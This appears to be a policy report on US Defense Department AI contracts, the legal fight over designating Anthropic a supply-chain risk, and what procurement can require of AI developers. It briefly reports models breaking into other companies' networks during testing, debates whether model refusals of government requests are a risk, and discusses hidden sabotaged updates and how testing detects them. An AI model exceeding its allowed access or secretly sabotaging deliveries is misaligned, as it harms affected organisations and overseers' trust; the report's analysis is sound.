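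Anthropic could lose every direct government sale and keep more than 99 per cent of its revenue. The Department may still have paid a large sum, because even a $100 million contract is less than 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $10 billion a year. Anthropic says it had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the ceiling of its defence agreement.

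According to the same filing, Anthropic could lose commercial customers and partners because of the dispute. The government can therefore put far more of Anthropic's business at risk than government purchases account for.

xAI is also more exposed than its own contract suggests. Musk's companies have won more than $38 billion in US government contracts over the years, Fortune (2025) reports, and in June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel all of them. SpaceX told investors that strong relations with government agencies are critical to its business. Now that Grok belongs to SpaceX, a quarrel over an AI model could put rocket launches at risk. Google has a large enough commercial business to absorb such a quarrel much more easily.

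In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each, according to the government's central purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). OpenAI presumably set the price that low to win users and later orders.

Suppose the Department eventually paid a hypothetical $10 a month for each of its 3 million people. That would be $360 million a year, far more than the yearly ceiling on one prototype agreement. But if it split the orders evenly between the suppliers of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, each would get $120 million. Using several suppliers protects the Department from lock-in, but it also gives each supplier less reason to develop something only the Department wants. Officials might restore some of that incentive by moving most of the orders to the supplier whose model did best on military tasks.

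### Side projects and the main models

Custom models are the clearest example of new work. Engineers usually make one by further training a copy of a finished general model on a smaller set of examples, such as documents with classification markings, which leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic says it was the first frontier company to provide custom models for national security customers. In July 2025, xAI announced that it would build custom models for use in classified settings.

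In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which relies partly on unnamed sources, the commentator thezvi describes Anthropic's Claude Gov as a special model that handled classified material better and had skills for national security work. According to thezvi, Anthropic kept refusals and classifiers in place and sent engineers to help run the model. If this is right, a company can adapt a model extensively for the military without removing its safeguards.

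The 2025 agreements cannot have caused all of this work. R&D World dates ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's version for government agencies, to January 2025 and Claude Gov to June, a month before Anthropic's agreement. The companies may still have built them because they expected government orders. Anthropic had been working with Palantir and Amazon since November 2024 to bring Claude into secure government systems. Government demand probably led companies to do research they would not otherwise have done, but it is much harder to attribute that research to any one contract.

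Changes to refusals made for the military could reach commercial products indirectly. If engineers learned to loosen a model's refusals for military analysts without loosening them for everyone, they could use the same method for doctors or security researchers. Security work done for the Pentagon might similarly help a company sell to banks. But AI companies already have commercial reasons to do both kinds of work, and no public evidence links a feature of a general model to a military requirement.

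The main models are the least likely to change, because training decisions have to suit many other users. Suppose a company judges its main model by the average score on 50 equally weighted benchmarks, one of them military. A change that gains 10 points on the military benchmark raises the average by 0.2 points, so the company would reject it if the other 49 scores each fell by slightly more than 0.2 points. A military benchmark could still influence the choice between two training methods that are otherwise equally good, and nobody outside the company would notice.

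ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025. Even if all of the Department's half-million heavy users of generative AI used ChatGPT, they would be 0.1 per cent of that total. They mostly seem to want help with documents, as other office workers do, so a company that improved its general model for accountants would also be improving it for military logisticians.

At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief AI officer, said that computing capacity was short and that the Department needed models of the right size for each task. This could encourage research on smaller, cheaper models. But civilian customers also pay for computing, so a new small model would be weak evidence of military influence unless its design met some need that only the military had.

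On the public evidence, the agreements have probably added side projects without changing the direction of the companies' main research. This conclusion is firmest for Google, because of its size, and for OpenAI, because its agreement shows little money committed. It is much less certain for xAI.

### What the redactions hide

Citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, the government blacked out the descriptions of deliverables that it added to the agreements as the project grew. These passages are the most likely to show whether the Department ordered research on general models or only on military copies. The blacked-out text on Mission Models would settle the dispute over refusals and might also show how much separate training OpenAI promised to do.

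OpenAI's February 2026 contract has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. The section could describe the company's power to monitor how the military uses its models, or the Department's power over the company's system. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but those companies' contracts for classified networks might, and The Intercept is still waiting to receive them.

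Even a complete contract would show only what the Department ordered. To trace an effect on a company's research, an investigator would also need a record of which military benchmarks, if any, the company's researchers later used on the general model.

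## The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The contracts the Defense Department released are heavily redacted, but Anthropic's lawsuits have made public many of the emails, memos and sworn statements about its dealings with the Department. The two sides disagreed over a lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, to which Anthropic wanted two exceptions. In February and March 2026, the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and from every firm that works for the military. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

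### The demand for all lawful uses

The Department had raised no security concerns about Anthropic before the dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, four months before the company won its $200 million agreement. It also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

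Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude with trained refusals, monitoring software and a usage policy that customers must accept. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for Department work was also looser and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing this policy and cannot see how the Department uses the model.

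In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put the "all lawful uses" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company essential to national security would not normally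 be considered too dangerous to use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### What each side argued

The Department's case starts from democratic control. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, while Congress and the courts set the legal limits. If a supplier adds its own limits, its unelected managers decide some military questions.

Somebody also has to interpret those limits. An analyst who searches phone records for one foreign agent may collect data on thousands of Americans, and the Department and Anthropic could disagree about whether that is mass surveillance. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. The court found no other sign that Anthropic wanted a role in operations, but even a rare phone call could be a serious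 problem for a commander with minutes to act. Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

Anthropic's case rests partly on technical knowledge. It trained and tested Claude, so it has good reason to know where the model fails, and Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold billions of records that its staff could never read together, but a model could combine them into a profile of every American. A lawful-use clause would permit this until Congress changed the law. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and he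 repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two exceptions would rarely have restricted the Department's work. Anthropic and the Department would still have had to agree on who decides unclear cases, such as a defensive system that must fire at an incoming missile before a person can react.

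Each side's argument is a good reason to end the contract. The Department could buy from a supplier that accepts its terms, and Anthropic could decline work it thinks unsafe. Stopping other companies from using Claude requires a further argument. The Department argues that contractors may build Claude into products they sell to the military, and that ending its own contract with Anthropic would not remove Claude from those products. This is a real problem, but the Department did not mention it when it made the designation, and ordinary procurement rules already seem to cover risky subcontractors.

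### The presidential order and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

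The legal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March. For one of the designations, the Department's rules called for an assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael was the official negotiating with the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

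That email is good evidence that officials were still using the threat of exclusion to get a contract. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Officials could have wanted a deal with a company they distrusted, but if they believed in March that Anthropic might do this, it is hard to see why they thought a new contract would help.

Hegseth used two laws, which define the risk differently.

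| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
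| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The Department may keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress passed that law because it feared hidden sabotage of military networks, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Department also had to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin found no sign that it had done more than assert that none were available.

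Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. The Department had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years and had praised Claude. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In her view, that tied the punishment to the company's public statements, and the government had not shown that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly.

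The government's technical argument changed during the case. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it could not access a model after delivering it, and that the Department and its contractors test each new version before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a deliberately corrupted update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

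Lin blocked the section 3252 designation, the presidential ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin's ruling still allowed the Department to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

### How the appeals court treated Claude's training

The case in Washington concerned only the designation under section 4713. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Department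 reaffirmed the designation in June.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September. He began with the fact, which Anthropic does not dispute, that the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He read "manipulate" to mean roughly "arrange, operate, or control", which covers training a model to behave in a particular way. He held that the supplier's motive does not matter under section 4713. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions.

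Katsas then reasoned that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contractual restrictions by training them into the model. The two sides had also disagreed about whether those restrictions covered an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On this reasoning, Anthropic could create a risk even without access to the model after delivery.

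The evidence for that fear was mixed. The majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved them. The refusals described in the California ruling happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The government also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Department before the ban that the company had no objection.

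Testing before deployment would catch some of the failures that worried the majority. A deliberate restriction would be much easier to find than a rare, random failure. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse to select targets, the model would refuse most such requests, so testers would need to try only a few. They would probably miss the restriction only if Anthropic had hidden it. That would be sabotage, and the majority did not accuse the company of planning it. If a new version instead wrongly refused one military request in 10,000 at random, testers who tried 1,000 requests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a refusal. But random failures can affect any company's model, so they are not a reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

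The majority's concern is more convincing if the Department has no alternative. Officials who find an unacceptable restriction while testing a new version can reject that version, but they may then have to keep using an old one or have no model at all. The Department's dependence on Claude for classified work was a strong reason to bring in other suppliers, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude.

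The Department had not given Anthropic the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires, but the majority held that this did not change the result, according to Mondaq. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The two rulings' interpretations of the statutes are compatible, since the word "adversary" appears only in the law before the California court. Their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile, because Lin found on essentially the same facts that the government had punished the company for its speech.

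Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote section 4713 to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her objection has force because every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority answered that Congress wrote "any person" and did not limit the law to foreign adversaries.

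### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

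Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Lawyers advising contractors read the ruling differently. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, in the National Law Review, says the government could use section 4713 against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

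Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins. The request for a rehearing was still pending in the second half of November.

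### Replacing Claude

The Department first gave its offices until 1 September, 180 days from 5 March, to remove Anthropic's products. Mondaq gives a later deadline of 30 September. On 11 September Vincent reported that the Department expected to finish moving its classified work to other models by October. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Department still used Claude and said it did not for "war activities" or its supply chain, an answer that does not rule out other uses.

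The Department does not seem to have published what the switch cost, but its contractors bore some of the expense. Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts and frozen partnerships, and had to re-engineer products they sell to the government. Any change of supplier would have caused some of those costs, but the sudden ban and its unclear scope must have made them worse.

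The Department announced its agreements with seven other suppliers nine weeks after the ban, whereas Anthropic's facility clearance had taken 18 months. This is weak evidence of a much faster process, because companies such as Microsoft and Amazon already had long experience of classified work. The start-up Reflection would be a better test, but only if the Department disclosed when it began vetting the company and when it first used the company's models on a classified network.

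The new agreements allow "lawful operational use", but OpenAI's stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are almost the same as the two exceptions Anthropic wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July statement that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

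OpenAI's deal suggests that the Department objected more to the wording of Anthropic's exceptions, or to Anthropic's power to interpret them, than to their subjects. Amodei runs a competitor and was angry when he called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, but the published terms do not show who would decide whether a disputed use was allowed.

Michael later described Anthropic's restrictions as broader, telling CNBC on 20 November that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. But Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude to develop weapons, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He may have meant the stricter commercial policy, which could matter to contractors that use ordinary Claude.

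### Anthropic's losses and its flotation

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It expected to lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Department. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

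These figures were a forecast of what would happen if all the measures took effect. Lin suspended the broadest ones on 26 March, a month after the ban. By September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). No court has established an amount. The remaining exclusion is much narrower than the original. Contractors may still use Claude for commercial or office work unrelated to a defence contract that bars it, although they may have to document that the work is separate.

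Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its flotation, the most any company had raised in one, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It sold the shares at $83 each and joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, where they closed at $97.17 on the first day. Investors knew about the designation and evidently thought the company could do well even so. They might have paid more without it, so the sale does not show that Anthropic's losses from the designation were small.

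Anthropic could more easily have lost access to computing capacity than to investors. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December. Two days' rent would be about $200 million, the ceiling of its defence agreement.

SpaceX is a military contractor, so Hegseth's original order would have barred it from this deal. The order would also have applied to any cloud company that works for the Department. The order could have greatly reduced how much research Anthropic could do and forced it to choose which projects to keep. The companies announced their deal in May, after Lin had suspended the order.

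### Exclusion as pressure on other suppliers

The two rulings make a limited ban more credible and a total ban less credible. Suppose a company expects to lose $3 billion if the government bars contractors from all dealings with it, and $300 million if the ban covers only the contractors' military work. The probabilities below are invented, and assume that the government will impose one of these bans if the company refuses a demand.

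| | Chance of a total ban | Chance of a limited ban | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rulings | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | $1.2 billion |
| After the rulings | 1 in 20 | 19 in 20 | $435 million |

With these figures, a company that would lose $800 million by accepting the demand would have accepted it before the rulings but would refuse now. That loss could include resignations, customers who object, and damage to the company's reputation for safety. The government's victory in Washington may therefore have reduced its power over a company that sells mainly to civilians. The result would reverse if the full D.C. Circuit or a higher court changed either probability.

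A specialist defence supplier has more reason to accept a demand than Anthropic had. If nearly all its customers are the Department and its contractors, a ban limited to military work could put it out of business, and a small firm might not be able to afford two lawsuits. Some suppliers will probably drop restrictions before officials ask, which would leave no public dispute to study.

### Whether anyone's research changed

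There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed its research to satisfy the Department. It kept both exceptions and accepted the exclusion. On 30 November Amodei announced that, until at least January, each new model would spend an extra six weeks in a stage meant to align it with human values, and that the company had moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Amodei explained these changes to staffing and scheduling as a way to allow more time for safety checks. Dima does not connect them to the Department, which had pressed Anthropic for fewer restrictions.

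The exclusion may have reduced Anthropic's work on Claude Gov. The company has less reason to adapt a model for classified military documents if the Department will not buy it, and it no longer gets feedback from most of the people who would use it for that. This is an inference, and other agencies could still want such a model. Several agencies were interested in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it in April. Because commercial customers also want Mythos, government interest in it gives Anthropic little reason to change direction.

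Rivals gained the classified work that Anthropic lost, and probably did more to adapt their models for military use as a result. It is hard to attribute a change in research direction to the exclusion, because the disputed OpenAI text containing the request for "minimal refusal rates" dates from early February, about three weeks before the ban. If OpenAI did new research on refusals because of that request, it was responding to the Department's general demand for fewer limits, which Hegseth had already made policy in January. The later treatment of Anthropic could still have made OpenAI and others more willing to continue.

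The D.C. Circuit's ruling may matter more for future research than the ban, because it treats training a model to refuse requests as a possible ground for excluding a company. A company can respond by training a separate military copy with fewer refusals and leaving its main model unchanged, but that may not be enough if contractors use the ordinary commercial model to write code or design parts for the Department. The Department's order against Anthropic covers all the company's products in such work, so a supplier trying to avoid exclusion might also reduce refusals in its general model. No company has publicly said it has done this.

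Outside researchers could look for such a change by putting the same lawful military questions to public models released before and after February 2026, from companies that sell to the Department and companies that do not. A larger fall in refusals among the Department's suppliers would suggest that its pressure had affected their commercial products. Few companies build frontier models, and they often change what their models refuse for commercial reasons, so the researchers would also need questions on sensitive civilian subjects for comparison. If refusals fell equally on both kinds of question, the Department's pressure would be an unlikely cause.

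## What procurement can and cannot require of frontier AI developers

The Defense Department has used its contracts to ask AI companies for fewer restrictions on their models. A government could also refuse to buy a model until the developer has tested it, secured it and let outside evaluators examine it.

### The case for governing by purchase

A buyer can set such conditions without a new law, and government agencies buy a lot of AI. In 2023 Senator Gary Peters said that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, according to *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024). *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that policymakers have overlooked purchasing as a "critical regulatory lever". Until December 2018, agencies generally had to choose the lowest qualifying bidder even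 for information technology, so vendors had little reason to spend money making their products more rigorous or transparent.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that agencies already make policy when they buy AI, usually without noticing. Its opening example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. One defendant appealed to the state's Supreme Court, but the courts could not establish how the software used gender. The state had apparently left that choice to the vendor.

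But Mulligan and Bamberger do not think ordinary purchasing can fix this. Purchasing rules promote low prices and fair competition, and generally let only losing bidders challenge a decision. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the purchase of such a system like other policymaking, with expert advice, public participation and stated reasons. They support demanding more from vendors but warn against letting procurement officials write the demands alone.

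One precedent is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services that agencies want to use. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought this accreditation, so the condition influenced what they worked on. But the process is often slow, and in the meantime the companies sold their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

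When a government requires certain practices, suppliers might extend them to all their customers, because running one secure service can be cheaper than running two. FedRAMP is weak evidence for this, since a company can build a separate version for government, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Gov. The Minuteman missile programme is better evidence, since its strict tracking of faulty parts also helped the chip makers' later customers.

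The case for governing frontier AI through procurement rests on five premises: the government has enough leverage over developers, its contract terms can cover training and internal use, its goals as a buyer match what is needed for public safety, it can check compliance, and its terms will outlast an administration.

### The purchasing rules of 2025 and 2026

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memos on AI in April 2025. Holland & Knight's *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts* explains that agencies must test "high-impact" uses of AI before they begin, assess their effects and keep monitoring them. These are uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to stop any that did not meet the minimum practices. The memo on AI use does not cover national security systems, so it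 leaves out much of what the Defense Department does.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, wrote a standard contract clause. It published a broad draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026, revised it in June after industry objected, and issued a narrower version in September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe the September version.

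| | March draft | Final clause, in force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor sells to the government or uses in the work | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Foreign technology | Banned, including components | Contractors must favour American systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Accuracy | Commercial efforts to make the system truthful and nonpartisan | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
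| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected security incident | Within 72 hours, if the incident affects a model used for the contract and may affect government data |

The clause applies to GSA's contracts, not to the prototype agreements the Defense Department negotiates itself. It is still the best available test of what the government can get AI suppliers to accept.

### Does the government have enough leverage?

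Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. If a contract term drove away 1 per cent of its other customers, the company would lose about as much revenue as it earns from the government. A developer in this position will probably accept conditions that take little effort, such as supplying documents or giving notice of a new version, but refuse any that would delay or weaken its main product.

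GSA's retreat fits this pattern. It dropped the ban on foreign components and most of the detailed neutrality rules. Some of these changes were probably sensible corrections, so they are not purely evidence of the industry's strength. GSA also kept the final clause's override of suppliers' commercial terms, which matters a great deal to them.

Small contractors have less room to refuse. Many sell through GSA's schedule, a catalogue of contracts that agencies can order from. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) reported that the March draft would have given them 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place on the schedule. A contractor that broke the terms might also have faced triple damages under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government. The article's example is a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would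 have been responsible for the developer of the model in its product, even though it uses the model under standard online terms it cannot negotiate.

The final clause still holds contractors responsible even when they don't control the underlying model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The pressure therefore falls hardest on the companies with the least influence over the model. It may still reach the developer indirectly, since publishing one set of documents is easier than answering the same questions from hundreds of resellers.

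The government can increase its leverage by acting as a single buyer. GSA's schedule also serves state and local governments, so a developer that rejects the terms could lose state and local sales as well as federal ones. Anthropic's dispute with the Department showed that exclusion is a much stronger threat than a lost sale, but a company willing to go to court can resist even exclusion.

### Do contract terms reach training and internal use?

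A developer's models can do harm before anyone buys them. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. GSA's clause would not have covered those tests because it applies to models that a contractor delivers to the government, and it requires contractors to report an incident only if it may affect government data.

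Even the broader March draft placed few requirements on how developers train models. It let the government test a system "as deployed and configured for government users", which excludes unreleased models. It also barred systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies, but explicitly did not require the supplier to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

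One term in the final clause does apply to training. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. A developer whose commercial customers also want accurate answers can meet this requirement without changing much.

Other terms keep government work separate from commercial work. A contractor may not use government data to train models for other customers without permission. It must reserve custom versions for the government and normally delete them when the contract ends. These terms sensibly protect confidential records, but they also limit the kind of reuse through which Chinese police data seems to have changed commercial software. The final clause still lets companies keep general improvements that do not derive from government data or reveal it.

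A government is free to require a developer to report serious incidents anywhere in the company, or to let evaluators test a model before release. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements already provide for company briefings on how future models may develop. But a term that covers the whole company is a greater burden on the developer than one limited to the government's copy of a model, and the contract is worth the same either way. The government therefore has the least leverage over the developer's wider work, where outside scrutiny is most needed.

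### Does the buyer want what public safety needs?

The Department and the public both benefit when a supplier prevents the theft of its models. Emil Michael, the Department's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that Chinese developers were copying American models and removing the guardrails. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he feared the copies could help in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This concern is consistent with wanting the Department's own copy to refuse fewer requests, because a cleared analyst is a different user from an unknown customer.

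The Department's interests and the public's are more likely to diverge over how fast to deploy AI and which uses to permit. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, which sets annual military policy, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Officials can pursue both aims, but commanders who need a model urgently will not always want to wait for another test.

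GSA's March draft had a similar tension. It required suppliers to remove some refusals, but also to notify the government within seven days if a change weakened the model's safety guardrails. It also gave the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", though GSA seems to have pulled back from this in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

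Limiting a supplier to lawful requests protects the public only as well as the law does. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic senator Warren (2026) points out that the Department buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Department answers that closing such gaps is a job for Congress. That is also a reason not to rely on contracts for public safety, because the officials who negotiate them are buying for the armed forces and do not consult the public.

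### Can the government check compliance?

A contract can make testing much easier. Under the March draft, GSA could run automated tests at any time, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose, and suppliers had to provide the necessary connections. Keeping the benchmarks secret is useful because a developer cannot train its model to pass questions it has never seen.

The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failure is. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random tests reveal at least one failure is

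1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Running 30,000 tests gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests. If the Department tests eight suppliers and each releases four versions a year, it would need 960,000 tests a year. If a specialist needs two minutes to judge each answer, the work would take about 18 people full-time. The Department could easily afford that for one kind of task, but fifty kinds would take about 900 people unless software could do most of the judging.

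The Department's testing capacity seems to be shrinking. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would add considerably to the same office's workload by requiring it to make sure that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Congress sets the final budget and could restore the money.

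Congress also lacks much of the information it needs to check the Department. In her letter of 6 July 2026, Warren asks for the full terms of the agreements with suppliers for classified networks, which she counts as eight because she includes Oracle. She asks whether all eight have the same terms, and whether the Department offered any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. She also asks what tests the Department uses to compare models for a particular task. She writes that when the Department announced the agreements, the only evidence of success it gave was how much its staff used AI.

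Warren, a strong critic of the administration, is right that usage figures don't measure accuracy. The Department has good reasons to keep some details secret, since published test questions lose their value and a list of weaknesses would help an enemy. But it could still give Congress the contract terms and test results in classified form. Congress may also find it harder to get answers from the companies. The newsletter Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports that a November executive order requires federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work.

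Supplier reports cannot fully replace government tests because, as Khlaaf argues, companies that report the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. GSA's final clause requires a model to provide a summary of the steps it recorded, but not an explanation of its internal reasoning. Such a log could help an investigator by showing which files a model opened, but it would often not show why the model made a mistake.

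### Do the terms outlast an administration?

Purchasing rules are easy to change. In January 2025 President Trump, who had revoked President Biden's AI order, directed a review of everything officials had done under it. GSA published three versions of its clause in seven months and plans a formal rulemaking that could produce a fourth. Michael told senators that the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023, "absolutely needs updating", and predicted that such policies would change more often than in the past.

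Frequent changes to procurement requirements are partly a strength, because a rule written for the models of 2023 may not suit those of 2026. But a developer is less likely to reorganise its research around a requirement that may disappear within a year or two. It has more reason to meet the requirement in a separate unit, as VHSIC contractors did.

A requirement can last if the industry finds it useful, as chip designers did with the Defense Department's hardware description language, VHDL. Standard formats for incident reports or test results might spread the same way. A limit on what the military may do with a model probably would not, since few other customers have a use for it.

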